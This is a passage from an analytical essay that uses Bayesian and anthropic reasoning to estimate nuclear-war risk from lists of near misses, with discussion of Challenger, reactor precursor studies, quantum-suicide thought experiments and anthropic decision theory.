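(k/T) × 1/(k + 2) = (1/T) × k/(k + 2)

With 60 incidents in the same 40 years, the risk would be 2.4% a year, and no number of incidents could raise it above 1/40, or 2.5%. On this prior, the number of incidents nearly cancels out, so the estimate depends mostly on the length of the period. If we count from 1945 to the report's publication in 2014, the same thirteen incidents give about 1.3% a year.

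The uniform prior is also very pessimistic. It implies a 1 in 2 chance that the first incident ends in war, and only a 1 in 14 chance that humanity survives all thirteen. The table compares it with two more optimistic priors, which someone who started with the uniform prior would hold after seeing 8 or 98 earlier incidents end safely.

| Average q before the record | Annual risk with 5 incidents in 40 years | With 13 incidents | With 60 incidents |
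|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

If someone already thought that incidents rarely lead to war, a longer list should raise their estimate of the risk of war, because it raises their estimate of λ a lot and lowers their estimate of q only a little.

### How close did they come?

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped practice depth charges on one of them, B-59, to force it to the surface. Washington had warned Moscow about these charges, but nobody had told the submarine commanders. As Lewis and colleagues describe it, Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach Moscow, thought war might already have begun, and said he would sink the American ships. Firing the torpedo required the consent of three senior officers, and one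 of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders.

This version comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who was on board. The National Security Archive, an independent archive of declassified documents, calls his account of the order to assemble the torpedo controversial. Arkhipov resented the story. In his only known public statement about it, he described what happened after the submarine surfaced, when an American plane's searchlights blinded and shocked Savitsky. He worried that Savitsky might have ordered a dive on instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them.

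Peace News compares Orlov's account with those of two other officers. All three say that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and then changed his mind. But such an order doesn't necessarily mean that a captain intends to fire. On B-130, another of the four submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov also had his crew prepare torpedoes, mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for reluctance. The rules on that submarine would have let Shumkov and the political officer launch without a third officer's consent.

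In the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, satellites signalled five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov judged the warning false, partly because a real attack would probably have used far more. He could not launch anything himself, though popular accounts often make him the last barrier to nuclear war. His superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and they could have checked it against ground radar.

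Suppose there was an even chance that another officer would have passed on the alarm, and a 2% chance that the leadership would then have launched. That makes the chance of war 1%. If the leadership had a 20% chance of launching, the chance of war was 10%. Historians could agree about everything Petrov did and still disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of war, because they have to estimate what the leadership would have decided in a situation it didn't face.

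### Lists and models

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because individuals prevented the use of nuclear weapons several times by disobeying protocol. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

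Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents, perhaps the largest such list at the time. They sorted them into 14 scenarios with two main branches. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and chooses to strike first. In the other, a state wrongly believes that it is under attack and means to retaliate. Each branch has its own rate of incidents and its own chance of escalation, so

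annual rate of nuclear war = λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂

Baum and colleagues do not put numbers into this formula, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came. One of their 60 entries is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. If we treat the other 59 as survived incidents over 72 years, the uniform prior gives an annual risk of 1.3%. This is almost the same as the figure from the Chatham House list since 1945, although Baum and colleagues' list is more than four times as long.

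Other researchers have divided the path to war into steps, as Martin Hellman did in 2008 for a crisis like the one over Cuba. Baum and colleagues report his estimates of 0.06 initiating events a year, a one in three chance that such an event becomes a full crisis, a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying the four gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, the range quoted in CRASSH's *Less Hollywood more car crash*. Hellman based the first two numbers on history, but the last two are guesses, and they account for the whole width of the range.

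*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models wars between the United States and Russia that begin with a false alarm. In the model, an alarm has to pass through a series of increasingly senior conferences before the president decides whether to launch. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a collection of published estimates, gives the paper's range for the probability of such a war as 0.0001% to 7% a year. It dismisses 7% as a constant rate because that would have meant a 99% chance of war within 70 years. This argument uses survival as evidence, so anyone who thinks survival tells us nothing about the risk can't use it.

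*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50%, or more than 1% a year at a constant rate. Lundgren's figure differs from Hellman's partly because he considered wars that begin in a crisis, by accident, or out of a conventional war, while Hellman modelled only one kind of crisis.

### What is wrong with the lists

People choose which incidents to count afterwards, and their choices differ. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* takes eleven of its twenty cases from the Cuban missile crisis, although by the list's own dates one of them, a bomber's navigation error on 23 August 1962, happened more than seven weeks before the crisis began. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) has one incident fewer than the 2014 report.

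Other incidents are missing because governments keep them secret. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and they warn against judging open governments more dangerous just because more of their mistakes are known. Secrecy can bias q as well as λ, because the published incidents will look too safe if officials hide the worst ones, or too dangerous if journalists mostly uncover the dramatic ones.

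The incidents also differ in severity. In 1961, a bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to a declassified report quoted in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, a single low-voltage switch prevented a major catastrophe. But an explosion there would have led to war only if someone had taken it for an attack and retaliated. In 1960, American warning systems reported a Soviet missile launch with 99.9% certainty, and officers eventually worked out that the radar had detected the rising moon. A simple count gives both incidents the same weight as B-59.

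The near misses are also not independent. Four of the thirteen Chatham House cases date from October and November 1962, though counting those four as one lowers the uniform-prior estimate only from 2.2% to 2.1%. Shared causes matter more because, as Baum and colleagues point out, high tension makes alarms more common and leaders more likely to believe them.

Suppose that in nine calm years there is one alarm a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing war. In a tenth year, during a crisis, there are eleven alarms, each with a 1% chance. The average year has two alarms, and the chance that an alarm causes war, averaged over the ten years, is 0.19%. Multiplying these gives an annual risk of 0.38%. The correct figure is about 1.2%, because most of the alarms come in the year when they are most dangerous.

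Forces and procedures have also changed since many of these incidents. Better equipment should make technical false alarms less common, and engineers usually repair a fault once they find it. The number of warheads fell by about two thirds between 1986 and 2013, but more countries now have them. An average over the whole period may therefore be a poor guide to the present. Bennett, writing on methods for assessing the risk of nuclear war, recommends close study of individual cases, partly because it can trace the paths by which a war nearly began. Unlike a count of incidents, such studies can show whether a particular path is still open.

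### Would we have seen the war?

Someone who thinks that survival shows nothing, because we would not have been alive to observe a war, has no reason to lower q from its starting value. With the uniform prior and the Chatham House list, q would stay at 1/2 and the annual risk at about 16%, however many more near misses we survived.

Baum and colleagues take a milder view, citing Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom for the claim that the risk is higher than the historical record suggests, because a large enough war would have left few people to study that record. As with volcanic eruptions, this correction leaves out the evidence that survival provides about the risk. In Taylor's calculation for a cold war, survival was evidence for the lower risk under both SSA and SIA.

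The Nuclear Fine-Tuning Argument tries to avoid that conclusion by assuming many worlds. It considers four near misses: Goldsboro, B-59, a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar operators mistook for a missile in 1995, and an accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980. In the Damascus accident, a dropped tool punctured a missile, which later exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo. If each incident had an even chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving all four was 1 in 16. After allowing for other incidents, the argument supposes that 95% of worlds like ours had a nuclear catastrophe before 2020, and that each catastrophe reduced the population by 95%.

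Most people alive today would then still live in worlds without a nuclear catastrophe, because the other worlds would have so few people. On this argument, our peaceful history should not surprise us and gives us no reason to think the risk was low. If there were many worlds, we would not need good safety procedures to explain why we survived, just as we would not need a designer to explain why our universe permits life if there were many universes.

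But a result can be unsurprising on one hypothesis and still be more probable on another. Let X be the share of worlds that have had a nuclear war, and s the share of the normal population that is alive after one. If you are a random draw from everyone alive now, your chance of finding no war in your past is

(1 − X) / (1 − X + sX)

When s is 5%, a surviving observer has about a 51% chance of finding no war if X is 95%, and a 99.7% chance if X is 5%. Finding no war therefore favours the lower risk by nearly 2 to 1, even on the argument's own assumptions.

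The table shows how the evidence depends on the number of survivors.

| Population alive after a war, as a share of normal | Chance of finding no war if X = 5% | Chance if X = 95% | Likelihood ratio for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| 50% | 97% | 10% | 10 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 99.7% | 51% | 1.9 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

These figures also rely on a reference class that contains only people alive now. An outside observer who watched one planet avoid war would get a ratio of 19 regardless of the number of survivors. The people on that planet should get the same ratio, by the reasoning about known chances that applied to eruptions.

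Nearly everyone would have survived a smaller nuclear war, so we would know if one had happened. In Hellman's model, a crisis leads first to the use of a nuclear weapon, which becomes a full-scale war between 10% and 50% of the time. For every full-scale war, there should therefore be between one and nine cases in which nuclear use stopped short of that. There have been none since 1945. For anyone who accepts the model, this is evidence that the chance of nuclear use is low, even if they completely discount the absence of a full-scale war.

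The Nuclear Fine-Tuning Argument also assumes that each of the four incidents had an even chance of ending in disaster, which nobody measured. If each had a 1% chance instead, the chance of surviving all four was about 96%, so survival took little luck. Survival is also evidence for the lower figure, because it is about 15 times as likely if each chance was 1% as if each was 50%. Adding other worlds makes it more likely that some world survives, but inferring from this that our own world was more likely to survive repeats the mistake in the inverse gambler's fallacy.

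### Failed predictions of doom

People also draw comfort from the record of failed predictions that the world would end. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the disasters that people expected to destroy civilisation, with fears about artificial intelligence as the current example. It suggests that the demand for such apocalypses exceeds the supply, since civilisation has survived so far. Ryan Briggs has made a similar argument from the failure of religious prophecies.

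One reply, based on the anthropic shadow, is that prophets of doom will always seem to have a bad record, however good they are, because we can check their predictions only if the world survives. This is true of predictions that everyone will die, but not of most of Palladium's examples, because many people would have survived a famine or a collapse of industry and recorded that the prediction had come true.

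A prophet's failed prediction is evidence against the prophet, even when the prediction was human extinction. If the prophet had a 90% chance of being right that we would die out this year, we had only a 10% chance of reaching the next one. If the prophet had no special knowledge, our chance was close to 100%. Reaching next year therefore favours the view that the prophet had no special knowledge by almost 10 to 1.

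A defender of the anthropic shadow might compare extinction to an assassin. Suppose many people each toss a coin ten times to estimate its bias, and the assassin kills everyone who gets more than five heads. The survivors' estimates will be too low on average. But, as with the eruption record, a survivor with four heads has no reason to correct her own estimate, because anyone with four heads would have lived whatever the coin's bias.

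A better reason not to rely on failed predictions is that they are mainly evidence about the methods people used to make them. If a preacher has named ten wrong dates, we should distrust the eleventh, but his errors reveal little about a physicist's estimate of an asteroid's path. A warning can also fail because people acted on it. If engineers repair a dam after someone predicts it will burst, the dam's survival doesn't show that the prediction was foolish.

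### When the observers survive either way

People disagree about near misses even when no selection effect is possible. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers on the ground had seen damage to these rings after earlier flights, and a shuttle disaster would not have prevented them from studying the record.

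Some managers had treated the earlier damage as a sign of safety. When gas eroded one ring to a depth of one third of its radius, they described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning in an appendix to its report. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of something they did not understand. He argued that if a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through, nobody would say the bridge had a safety factor of three because it had not yet collapsed.

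The commission counted heat damage to the rings on seven of 24 earlier flights. With the uniform prior, seven survived incidents give a 1/9 chance that the next is fatal. The risk per flight is then

7/24 × 1/9 ≈ 3.2%

or about 1 in 31. Feynman reported estimates of roughly 1 in 100 from working engineers and 1 in 100,000 from management. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The crude rule was too pessimistic by a factor of about two, and the managers were too optimistic by a factor of more than a thousand.

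The rule also doesn't account for temperature. On the night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold could harm the rings. They compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damage and saw no clear pattern. The commission included the flights without damage, and found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above but on all four at 63°F or below. The forecast for the morning of the launch was around freezing. A list of nuclear near misses has the same fault. It leaves out the crises and alarms that went smoothly, so we can't use it to tell which conditions make an alarm dangerous.

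Because some incidents come closer to disaster than others, nuclear power regulators estimate the risk from each one separately. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to study accident precursors, which are events that could have been steps towards a damaged reactor core. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and work out the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in a thousand.

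In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators did not notice for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The earlier incident had shown how such an accident could happen, although it caused almost no harm.

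The same method would change how we use the Chatham House list. Suppose historians gave one of the thirteen incidents, aboard a submarine, a 10% chance of causing war, two others 2% each and the remaining ten 0.1% each. The chances add up to 15%, or about 0.4% a year over 40 years. The submarine incident supplies two thirds of the total, so a dispute about what happened there could matter more than whether the list has 13 entries or 60. Reactor analysts have better data, because they can test valves and collect failure rates from many plants, while nobody has similar figures for how frightened officers behave.

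Experiments suggest that people often draw the wrong conclusion from near misses, even when they have good information. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each version. Participants rated the manager almost as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms by luck were more willing to take the risk than those who did not.

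In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. People became less inclined to protect themselves against the next storm when they were told only that a house had come through the last one unharmed, but more inclined when the description emphasized how close the storm had come to doing serious harm.

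## Should a survivor act differently from someone watching from outside?

Yudkowsky ended his post by asking whether, if the collider had failed 100 times in a row, you would keep it powered up and fire it only after something like nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash. The idea depends on many worlds, where a deadly machine would destroy the histories that had suffered such a disaster, so any survivors would be in histories that had not.

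On the blog Practical Ethics, Sandberg took the idea further, though not very seriously. He suggested linking the collider to a news feed so that it would start whenever the stock market fell, terrorists attacked or someone became ill, leaving only happy observers.

### Ten branches and one attack

Scott Alexander, posting as Yvain, was going to answer yes to Yudkowsky's question, but changed his mind after imagining ten branches of history in which CERN has promised to fire the collider a week after any major terrorist attack. Only the tenth branch has an attack, on 1 January 2009. The next day, people in the other nine branches are happy because nothing has happened to them, while those in the tenth have just survived an attack and know they have a few days to live. On 8 January, CERN fires the collider and kills them. The other nine branches are no better off than they would have been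 without the plan.

The plan raises the share of surviving branches without an attack from 90% to 100%, but only by removing the tenth branch from the count. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, compared it to shooting yourself in the head when someone steps on your foot, so that you are less likely to experience having it stepped on.

Alexander later noticed that he had treated the branches as separate before they split, but he thought his general point still held. Before the split, everyone faces a 10% chance of an attack, and under the plan that becomes a 10% chance of an attack followed by death. If there is only one history, the plan does the same harm without improving the average.

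The plan might deter terrorists if they knew that CERN would respond to an attack by ending the world. But this deterrence would work just as well if there were no other branches. One commenter expected the terrorists to attack the collider itself, which would leave CERN unable to turn it on.

The machine would also have to work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 branches have an attack. A deadly collider that fails one time in five would destroy 80 of them, leaving attacks in about 2% of the surviving branches. But a machine that has failed 100 times in a row will probably fail again. With a uniform prior for its failure rate, the chance of another failure is 101/102, so it would destroy only about one of the 100 branches with an attack. About 9.9% of the surviving branches would still have had an attack, compared with 10% without the plan.

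### The values behind the plan

Hanson gave a reason for refusing that does not depend on how well the machine works. He would not want to kill off most versions of himself, even if he were confident that the universe was infinite and that some version of him always lived somewhere.

Fallenstein pointed out that people who accept the plan cannot be adding up the values of the branches. Suppose a peaceful branch is worth 100, a branch with an attack 90 and an empty branch 0. Alexander's ten branches are worth 990 in total without the plan and 900 with it. To prefer the plan, someone would have to care about the average among surviving branches, which the plan raises from 99 to 100.

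This value is hard to live by, because destroying the worst branch raises the average whenever some branches are better than others. Someone who destroyed the branches with terrorist attacks for this reason should then destroy those with recessions, and then those with bad weather, until only the best branch was left. Hollerith suspected that such people do fear death, but feel that it is less bad if they live on in another branch.

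When a reader told Sandberg that the idea was at odds with our normal values, he wondered whether those values were a good guide. He pointed out that we rarely worry about how our actions affect the balance of happy and unhappy parallel worlds, and that the people in each world would have chosen to build their own device. He had also argued that if it is wrong to make one's own world less likely, nobody should play poker, because each hand is so improbable. But poker leaves people alive in every branch, whatever hand they are dealt, while a deadly collider kills everyone in some branches.

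### Replacing death with doing nothing

In 2023, Christopher King argued that if a survivor reasons as the anthropic shadow requires, her choices will conflict with her own earlier plans.

King imagines someone choosing a plan before a danger arrives. Wherever the plan leads to her death, he replaces death with a state in which she still exists but perceives nothing and has only one option, to do nothing. He gives this state the same value as death and the same effects on the rest of the world, so each plan's value stays the same.

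In the altered story she never stops existing, so there is no selection effect, and her best plan uses Bayes' rule in the ordinary way. The choices and payoffs are the same in the real story, so the same plan must be best there too. If she treats death as a special case when forming her beliefs, she will choose different plans for two problems that differ only in their description.

In his example, a coin has a zero on one side and a one on the other. It is equally likely to be fair or to land on zero every time, and you die if it lands on one. Before each toss, you state the probability that it will land on one. Your friend Timmy gets cookies according to how accurate you were, even if you die.

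Seven zeros in a row are 128 times more likely if the coin always lands on zero than if it is fair, so after seeing them, the probability of a one on the next toss is 1/258, or about 0.4%. Someone who thinks she has learned nothing from surviving would still say 25%. If you had to write down all your answers before the first toss, answering 1/258 for this case would also get Timmy the most cookies on average.

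One commenter objected that what people expect to feel after death can affect their choices. King answered that his imaginary state by definition begins only when all experience has ended, so an afterlife would postpone it.

Another described a game in which you toss several coins and die only if they all land on 1. With two coins, you may have seen each land on 1 at different times. You should then expect a one in four chance of dying on the next toss, even though you have survived so far. King agreed with the calculation, but said it would be the same if you won a diamond instead of dying.

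More seriously, the argument works only if someone can choose a plan before the danger. King admitted that he could not strictly apply it to the Cold War, which took place before he was born, though he thought it would be unnatural to suppose that things had changed at his birth. The prisoner's daughter, who was born after every marksman missed, is in the same position. Her father could have planned what she should believe if he lived to have her, and Bayes' rule would have given him the best plan. But she needs a further reason to adopt his plan as her own.

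### Two revolvers

A commenter in the same discussion proposed a game of Russian roulette using a revolver with one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. You can quit before the first round for a small prize, quit after it for a larger one, or play two rounds and win the largest if you survive. The commenter argued that surviving the first round gives you no information, because you could use the information only if you had survived.

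Suppose the revolver is equally likely to have two chambers or ten, and you spin the cylinder before each round. A thousand games in which people play both rounds would go as follows on average.

| Revolver | Games | Alive after one round | Alive after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chambers | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Ten chambers | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 530 |

After you survive one round, the probability that you have the two-chambered revolver falls from 50% to 250/700, or about 36%. Your chance of surviving the next round is 530/700, or about 76%. If you had learned nothing from the first round, that chance would still be 70%.

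This difference can affect what you do. Suppose that death is worth 0 to you, quitting at once 40, quitting after one round 73, and surviving both rounds 100. Before the game starts, the possible plans have these average values:

quit at once: 40

play one round, then quit: 0.7 × 73 = 51.1

play both rounds: 0.53 × 100 = 53

The best plan is to play both rounds. But if you don't treat your survival as evidence, you will abandon it after the first round, because a 70% chance of 100 is worth less than 73. Nothing unexpected has happened to justify the change, since you could only ever reach the second round by surviving the first.

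A friend who watched you survive would calculate the same 76% and advise you to go on. She would give the same advice if losing players fell into a permanent sleep instead of dying, because the numbers in the table would not change.

### Learning something and carrying on

In many such games, survival does not change the best plan, but the survivor may still have learned something. A game in which nobody dies helps show this.

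A player aims a six-chambered revolver at an antique vase. She spins the cylinder before every shot and earns £100 for each empty chamber. She can stop at any time and keep the vase. A bullet destroys the vase and ends the game, but she keeps her earnings. The revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or five.

If she keeps firing until the vase breaks, she will earn £500 on average with one bullet and £20 with five. At odds of 1 to 1, she can expect to earn £260, so she should start firing if the vase is worth £200. After one empty chamber, the odds are 5 to 1 that there is only one bullet, and she can expect to earn another £420. After two, the odds are 25 to 1. She keeps firing, as she would have if she had left the odds at 1 to 1.

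Her plan to keep firing does not change, because any news she gets while she still has a choice is good, and good news gives her no reason to stop. A bullet would be bad news, but it would end the game.

Now suppose the vase is worth £300. She should refuse to play, because £300 is more than £260. But if someone forces her to fire once and the chamber is empty, she can expect £420 from continuing, so she should go on. One commenter pointed out that being forced to play is relevant to risks of human extinction. Nobody asked people born after 1945 whether they wanted to live with nuclear weapons, and what they have learned from surviving can affect what they should do next.

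### Choosing a plan instead of a belief

In *No Anthropic Evidence*, Nesov turned simon's argument about the collider into a choice between plans. A hidden coin toss decides whether a gun is loaded. Each round, you either quit or toss your own coin. If it lands heads, you go on to the next round. If it lands tails, the trigger is pulled, which kills you if the gun is loaded and sets you free if it isn't. If you quit, you have a 75% chance of being shot, whether or not the gun was loaded. You have just tossed 1,000 heads in a row.

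Tossing 1,000 heads is equally probable whether or not the gun is loaded, so the chance that it is loaded is still 50%. You might suspect that it is loaded, because tails would then have killed you. If it were, you should quit, since you would toss tails eventually. But at 50%, you should keep tossing, because quitting has a 75% chance of killing you.

Some commenters found an exception. Suppose the gun is loaded on every branch of history or on none, as with a law of physics, while your own tosses are quantum events with different results on different branches. The table compares two plans.

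| Plan | Branches you survive on if the gun is loaded | If it isn't loaded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never quit | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Quit after the first head | 12.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Someone who wants to survive on as many branches as possible should never quit, while someone who mainly wants to avoid dying on all of them should quit after the first head. Both put the chance of a loaded gun at 50% and differ only in what they want. One commenter described the second preference as valuing survival logarithmically, so that losing half of the remaining branches is equally bad however few remain.

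A person with this preference would also be very reluctant to run a collider that had failed thirteen times. If the collider is deadly, the branches with thirteen failures are the only ones left, so losing most of them would be terrible. If it is safe, only one branch in 1.2 billion has thirteen failures, so a successful run in those branches adds almost nothing to the total. She would act as if the failures had multiplied the odds of danger by 1.2 billion, as Davis calculated, although her belief about the danger had not changed.

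A later note on the post *Anthropics made easy?* calls the post's method for calculating anthropic probabilities obsolete and adds that "decision theory considerations cannot be avoided". Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starts from decisions instead. He uses only the probability that an outsider would give to each possible world, not the probability that you are one observer or another, and assumes that identical people in identical situations will make the same choice.

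He applies this to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon for x pounds that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the gains from all her awakenings, her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she instead takes the average over the awakenings in each world, it is

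½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than 50p. These are the prices that SIA and SSA would suggest, since they give tails a probability of 2/3 and 1/2, but Armstrong does not need to decide which probability is right.

The problem of choosing a reference class becomes the problem of deciding whom Beauty cares about. If she includes one other person in her average, the most she will pay rises to 57p, and it approaches 67p as she includes more people. Even a selfish Beauty has to decide whether she would care about an identical copy who woke up in her place.

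Armstrong concludes that the doomsday argument gives us no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities warrant. But he does not claim that his theory is ideal. He assumes that people who are not identical have some way to settle disagreements over how to share the gains from acting together. Someone who goes through many such experiments would also want to know what she should expect to see.

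His method also takes the outsider's probabilities as given. Two people who care about the same histories in the same way could still disagree about running the collider if one starts with odds of a million to one against danger and the other with a billion to one.
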